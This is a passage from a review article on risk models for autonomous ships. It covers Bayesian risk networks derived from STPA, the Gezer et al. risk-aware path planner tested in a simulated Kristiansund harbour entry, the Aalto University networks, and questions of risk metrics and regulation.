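| 0.7 | 111.4 | 0.094 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 109.0 | 0.154 | 0.51 |

Lowering α from 0.9 to 0.3 made the path 8% longer and cut the mean hazard probability by 73%, but the worst trial hardly improved. That matters because a low average does not protect a ship on a bad voyage. Only α = 0.1 removed the bad cases, and its paths were 30% longer than at 0.9.

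The planner minimises the same hazard probability that the table reports, so a lower figure shows only that the search works. Showing that the paths are safer would require an independent measure, such as the number of collisions in a realistic simulator. The zeros in the table are also a reason for caution, since no ship at sea has a hazard probability of exactly zero. Kaya et al. supplied evidence to only five nodes of the network, and they accept that the network does not capture the full complexity of real operations. They have not yet tested the planner on a physical vessel.

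### The risk index and its limit

Later in 2026, Gezer and colleagues presented a more developed planner that also considers how severe an accident would be and rejects paths that exceed a risk limit at any sampled point. The network estimates the probability of each of five severity levels, for both grounding and collision, if the ship passes a given point on a given heading at a given time. The levels have weights of 0 for negligible, 4 for marginal, 16 for moderate, 64 for critical (such as a breached hull) and 256 for catastrophic (such as a death or the loss of the vessel).

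The planner multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results and divides by 256, which gives a score between 0 and 1 for each hazard. It then combines the two scores into a risk index:

r = 1 − (1 − r_grounding) × (1 − r_collision)

Suppose that at some point there is a 10% chance of a critical grounding and a 13% chance of a catastrophic collision, and all other outcomes are negligible. The grounding score is 0.1 × 64/256 = 0.025 and the collision score is 0.13. The index is 1 − 0.975 × 0.87 = 0.152, just above the limit of 0.15, so the planner rejects the path, although it would have accepted either hazard alone. Being able to reject combinations of causes and hazards that are tolerable separately is one of the better arguments for having a risk model.

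Read literally, though, the limit of 0.15 is very lax. A path on which the ship was certain to run aground and certain to collide, with moderate damage each time, would score 0.12 and pass. "Moderate" includes damage to the hull, propeller or rudder and minor injuries. In practice the planner would avoid such a path if it could, because its cost function also includes the index. With the chosen settings, one metre of water at an index of 0.01 adds as much to that function as ten metres at zero. Gezer et al. say that their probabilities serve to compare situations and are not accident frequencies. So the limit, too, is meaningful only within this network and with these weights, and a regulator could not compare it with a target such as one death per 10,000 person-years.

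### Into Kristiansund in simulation

Gezer et al. tested the planner on a simulated entry into the harbour of Kristiansund, through a narrow passage with shallow water on both sides. They gave the ship the dimensions of NTNU's 36-metre research vessel *Gunnerus*, but did not model how the real vessel moves. The simulated ship sails at a constant 3 metres per second (about 6 knots), and the planner may treat it as able to stop and turn on the spot. Other vessels hold their course and speed. In three successive plans from the same transit, the route shifted as another vessel moved through the area.

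The main result is that the planner can produce a new plan in time if its tree has no more than about 1,640 points. The planner extends its path in steps of 50 metres, which the ship covers in 16.7 seconds, so Gezer et al. required a new plan within that time. One risk calculation takes about 0.19 milliseconds, so nearly 88,000 can be done in 16.7 seconds. The number of calculations grows with the square of the number of points, because each new point has more neighbours to connect to. The case study used 1,500 points. At that size, each calculation could take up to roughly 0.23 milliseconds, which leaves a small margin.

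By the same arithmetic, if a more detailed network took ten times as long per calculation, the tree could have only about 520 points, and a sparse tree may miss a good path through a narrow passage. With the tested network, doubling the ship's speed would halve the deadline and reduce the tree to about 1,160 points. The test therefore partly resolves the earlier concern that a risk network would be too slow for predictive control, but only for a fairly small network and a slow ship.

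The study provides less evidence about safety, because it doesn't count collisions or near misses or compare the planner with one that handles risk more simply. The planner ignores the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, and may pass another vessel on the forbidden side if the estimated risk there is low. When several vessels are nearby, the network considers only the one that will come closest. Two moderately close vessels can leave a ship with nowhere to go, and this is not rare in a busy harbour. The planner also checks the risk at most at three points on each stretch of path, so it can miss a short peak between them.

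Gezer et al. also acknowledge that the formula for the index treats grounding and collision as independent, although the network links them through shared causes such as strong wind, which makes both more likely. The error is probably modest. If we treat the scores in the example above as probabilities, the formula gives a combined figure of 0.152. The correct figure would be 0.13 if the two hazards always occurred together and 0.155 if they never did. An error of this size can change a decision close to the limit, but it is too small to make a reckless route look safe.

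A more serious limitation is that the network does not represent uncertainty in its background knowledge, meaning its structure and the judgements behind its probability tables. The authors set the weights and variances in those tables themselves. If they were confident about one part of the network and guessing in another, the index would look equally precise in both, and the planner would not act more cautiously where they had guessed. They suggest collecting expert judgements more systematically, for example with the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. That could improve the estimates, but the index would still be a single number without a margin of error.

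## How other researchers used the paper and what they found missing

Most of the controllers and planners described so far come from the group that proposed supervisory risk control. Researchers elsewhere have been more interested in the first half of the paper by Utne and colleagues, which gives a procedure for turning a hazard analysis into a risk network. Some have built on this procedure or compared their own designs with it, and others mention it only in passing.

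*Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example of a paper that mentions the 2020 paper only in passing. It cites the 2020 paper once in a list of six works on system failures and once in a sentence summarising its framework, then uses a different method. Citations like these show that researchers know the 2020 paper, but not that they have tried its method. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also criticise research on autonomous ships as a whole for neglecting how operators think and how organisations supervise them.

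Utne's own group has sometimes used the framework loosely too. Kristensen, Liu and Utne (2022), in *Dynamic Risk Analysis of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, summarise it but build their network using the steps of another method. They study the AutoNaut, a small uncrewed vessel with wave propulsion and solar-powered electronics. Using more sensors and taking readings more often provides more information about its surroundings but uses more power. They therefore link each time step in the network to the next to model how the risk develops. On a 19-day mission off the Norwegian coast in 2021, the AutoNaut ran low on power in bad weather, lost contact with its operator and ran aground.

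### Three networks from Aalto University

The most detailed independent work comes from Aalto University in Finland, where researchers derived three risk networks from STPA, mainly to help people design safer systems.

| Network | Lowest nodes | Highest nodes | Unsafe control actions | Source of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, 2020 | 17 inputs such as weather | One hazard | 1 | None |
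| Seawater cooling, 2022 | Safety measures | Three losses and an overall risk level | 7 | Published failure rates, experts |
| Remote pilotage, 2023 | 33 causal factors | Seven losses | 23 | Finnish incident and accident data, experts |
| Remote pilotage with costs, 2023 | 19 safety measures | Four losses and their costs | 9 | As above, plus experts' estimates of what each measure achieves |

Chaal, BahooToroody and colleagues (2022), in *Towards system-theoretic risk assessment for future ships*, wanted to help designers choose between safety measures. Their example is a seawater cooling system for a ship's machinery, which is run by software and monitored from shore. The hazard is too little water flow, which can lead to a blackout. Using STPA, they identified seven unsafe control actions, such as failing to start the standby pump when the working pump fails, and nine causes.

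Chaal et al. put component failures and software errors where the 2020 network has conditions such as weather and traffic. Beneath each failure or error, they put the measures that could prevent it. They took constant failure rates from published sources and converted them to yearly probabilities. For example, a software function that fails ten times in a million hours has an 8.4% chance of failing within a year. They used expert opinion to estimate the effect of the measures.

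The best set of measures consisted of an alarm, software testing during design, regular checks of the control algorithm and a backup control module for the crew on shore. It cut the yearly probability of the hazard from 0.33 to 0.18, while a weaker set cut it only to 0.31. Chaal et al. calculated the starting figure of 0.33 without specifying which measures were in place, and the loss probabilities they give for a ship with none imply a higher figure of about 0.45. They conclude that designers should prioritize software testing and monitoring the health of the sensors. Their results support the advice on software, but they rank sensor monitoring among the least effective measures.

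This network gives a yearly probability, which can help a shipyard decide what to install but cannot guide a controller during the voyage, so it could not replace the one Utne and colleagues had in mind. Chaal et al. name the 2020 paper, along with its extension by Johansen and Utne, as the only earlier framework they know of that integrates an STPA analysis with a Bayesian network. They do not criticise the paper, and they agree that the traceable results of STPA make the network easier to build. Rekabi had already combined the two methods in 2018, for a railway traffic management system.

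Basnet, BahooToroody and colleagues (2023), in *Risk analysis methodology using STPA-based Bayesian network*, criticise the 2020 design by name, along with several others. They object that these studies cover only one hazard or have to limit the number of parents a node can have. Both objections fit the 2020 example, although Utne and colleagues had themselves warned that the probability tables grow exponentially as a node gains parents.

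Their own case is remote pilotage, in which a pilot advises a ship's master from shore instead of boarding the ship. They found 279 scenarios and grouped them into 33 causal factors, such as fatigue, language problems and radar failure. Five intermediate nodes then collect related factors, so that six kinds of human error by the pilot, for instance, feed into one node. They also used "noisy-OR" nodes, which treat each cause as acting independently. If cause i alone would produce the effect with probability pᵢ, the probability when several causes are present is

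1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

An analyst needs only one number for each cause instead of one for each combination. If every node had only two states, a node with eight parents, like the one for predicting an obstacle's intention in the 2020 network, would need eight numbers instead of 256. This step cut the pilotage network's table entries from 4,197,444 to 354.

In *Selecting cost-effective risk control option for advanced maritime operations*, Basnet, BahooToroody and colleagues (2023) added costs to part of this network. They used the model to evaluate all 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations of 19 measures that the pilotage service could adopt. The benefit of a combination is the reduction in expected loss minus the cost of the measures. The best combination included everything except extra training, quiet booths for the pilots, and additional radar and ship-identification equipment. Its benefit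 was €380,553, but the ten best combinations were within €2,511 of one another. Such small differences mean very little, because the experts had estimated each measure's effect on a five-step scale from 10% to 90%.

This paper mentions Utne et al. as one source of networks its method could be applied to. It also says that no existing study combining STPA with Bayesian networks offers a systematic way to choose measures by cost and benefit. That remark is about the literature in general and concerns choosing measures at the design stage. The controllers that Utne et al. sketched already weigh risk against cost during the voyage.

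### Where the probabilities come from

The Aalto group showed that an analyst can fill in the probabilities in a network derived from STPA, but some of the resulting figures are hard to believe. For remote pilotage, Basnet et al. used a year of incident reports from the state pilotage company Finnpilot, 13 years of reports from Finland's Safety Investigation Authority, and expert estimates for anything new. According to their model, 22% of pilotages would end in a collision or contact, and about one in 72 would kill someone, so a port with 1,000 remote pilotages a year would have about 14 fatal ones.

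These figures are probably due partly to the logic of the network. In the model, language problems occur in one pilotage in ten and always cause an unsafe action, which always causes a hazard. In reality, the master usually asks the pilot to repeat the instruction. The data may also exaggerate the danger, because people are more likely to report an incident if it ends in an accident, and investigators are more likely to examine serious accidents. But the model gives the loss of a ship a probability of zero, because the Finnish data contained no such case.

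Basnet et al. rate the overall uncertainty of their results as medium, partly because the experts agreed closely, though experts can agree and still be wrong. Their model may be better at ranking causes than at estimating how often accidents happen. A ranking is enough for some design decisions, but a supervisory risk controller has to compare the size of the risk with the cost of a delay.

This problem carries over to the cost study. Its expected loss without any measures is €453,286 per pilotage, and nobody would run a pilotage service at that price. The study also compares the benefit in one pilotage with the initial price of equipment that would last for many, which makes the measures look less worthwhile. The two errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

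Noisy-OR nodes, however, can underestimate the risk when causes reinforce each other. Suppose that fog, heavy traffic and a worn radar would each cause a late detection 5% of the time. With all three present, the formula gives 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If together they leave almost no time to see a small boat, the true figure might be 60%, which an ordinary table can include but the formula cannot produce from those inputs. Basnet et al. cite studies of other networks in which using noisy-OR nodes changed the results by less than 3%. The simplification could matter more for a ship's controller, which has to recognise dangerous combinations.

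Gezer and colleagues, in Utne's group, chose the weights in their 2026 planner themselves. The NTNU thesis *Methods and models for analyzing and controlling the safety in operations* addresses the related problem of uncertain evidence, such as a sensor reading that may be wrong. Accident data for autonomous ships are still missing, and neither work provides them.

### From a hazard to an actual loss

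The 2020 network ends at the hazard, while all three Aalto networks continue to the losses. In the cooling system results, insufficient flow has an 80% probability of leading to minor damage, 60% to a loss of cooling and 40% to severe damage, whatever its cause. Using the same probabilities for every cause simplifies the calculation, but a brief blockage and a total pump failure presumably do not cause the same damage.

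Basnet et al. inserted a layer of accidents between the hazards and the losses because they found little data on how often hazards lead to losses, but more on how often hazards lead to accidents and accidents to losses. They assume that a collision is equally harmful whether the pilot is on board or on shore, which is reasonable for remote pilotage because the ship still has its crew. The assumption may be wrong for a ship without a crew because, as Gezer et al. point out, nobody would be on board to contain the damage.

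Utne's group has also extended its networks to cover the severity of an accident. Johansen and colleagues already had nodes for it in their 2023 controller, as the 2026 planner does. In the planner's network, rescue resources in the area reduce the severity. A grounding near help is therefore rated less severe than one on a remote coast, a distinction the 2020 network did not allow.

### The supervisor on shore

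The 2020 network leaves out the supervisor on shore, but *A systematic review of human-AI interaction in autonomous ship systems* (2022) concludes that operators have an active role in safety, not just a backup role, and will need new skills and training.

Chaal et al. include the shore crew mainly as a safeguard. The crew's backup control module is among their most effective measures, but they analyse only the unsafe actions of the software. Their network does not include the possibility that a tired operator misses the alarm or takes over when the software was right. Basnet et al. do include stress, fatigue, distraction and poor situational awareness, both for the remote pilot and for the crew. Zhang et al. go further into the causes of such errors by combining STPA with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which traces an unsafe act back through the conditions that encouraged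 it to poor supervision and decisions by the organisation. Unlike Basnet et al., they do not use a Bayesian network, so a controller could not use their results directly.

Utne also wrote a paper with Johansen in 2024 on collaboration between humans and autonomous systems in supervisory risk control, listed in *CV Ingrid B Utne* (Utne, 2024). *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024), which Utne co-authored, used data from shore control experiments to study human error. Experiments like these could supply some of the missing probabilities, such as how often an operator notices a problem in time.

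The supervisor also needs to understand what the ship's system classifies as dangerous. Gezer et al. suggest sending the shore centre a map, made from the planner's calculations, that shows where the risk is high and whether grounding or collision is the main cause. This would be more useful than a bare warning, but they have not tested the map with operators, and someone who watches several ships may not have time to read it.

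### Which risk metric a controller should use

Kristensen and colleagues found that the choice of metric changes the path a vehicle takes. In the abstract of the 2025 review of risk metrics, Utne writes that a suitable metric should account for place and time, cover both "instantaneous" and "long-term" risk, and consider the effect of uncertainty.

A decision that lowers instantaneous risk can raise long-term risk. Suppose a ship needs ten minutes to pass through a strait and has a 0.1% chance of an accident in each minute. At half speed, the chance falls to 0.06% per minute, but the passage takes 20 minutes. A controller that uses only the current minute's risk slows the ship down, raising the risk of the whole passage from about 1.0% to 1.2%.

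Expected loss can also hide the risk of a rare disaster. A route with a certain loss of €10 and a route with a 1% chance of losing €1,000 both have an expected loss of €10. Gezer et al. mention alternatives that give more weight to the worst outcomes, such as conditional value at risk, which averages the loss over a chosen share of the worst cases. For the worst 5%, it is €10 on the first route and €200 on the second, so a controller using it would take the first. Engineers cannot calculate what share to use, because that depends on how much risk society should accept. Citing Utne's review, Gezer et al. say the choice of metric remains open.

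### The 2026 code and BREACH

According to Gezer et al., the International Maritime Organization's 2026 code for autonomous ships requires verification that a given operation is sufficiently safe. They argue that a ship must be shown to be safe both before and during operations, and that this makes online risk assessment necessary. They do not say that the code requires a risk model on board. A shipowner might try to meet the verification requirement with simulations, sea trials and strict limits on where the ship may sail.

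For now, the Aalto methods may be easier to fit into the regulatory process. Chaal et al. designed theirs to support the Formal Safety Assessment, which the International Maritime Organization uses to develop its rules. The 2018 guidelines for the assessment recommend Bayesian networks for estimating risk but do not include STPA.

In BREACH, a European Research Council project that runs from 2025 to 2029, Utne is now looking for a general way to couple risk models with control algorithms and AI. The project funded Kaya's and Utne's contributions to the 2026 planner, which addresses a small part of this problem. Gezer et al. require a risk network to use inputs that the planner can calculate at any point on a possible route, and to output a probability and a severity for each hazardous event. Any network that meets these requirements can replace theirs, so a risk analyst could improve the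 probabilities without a control engineer having to rewrite the planner.
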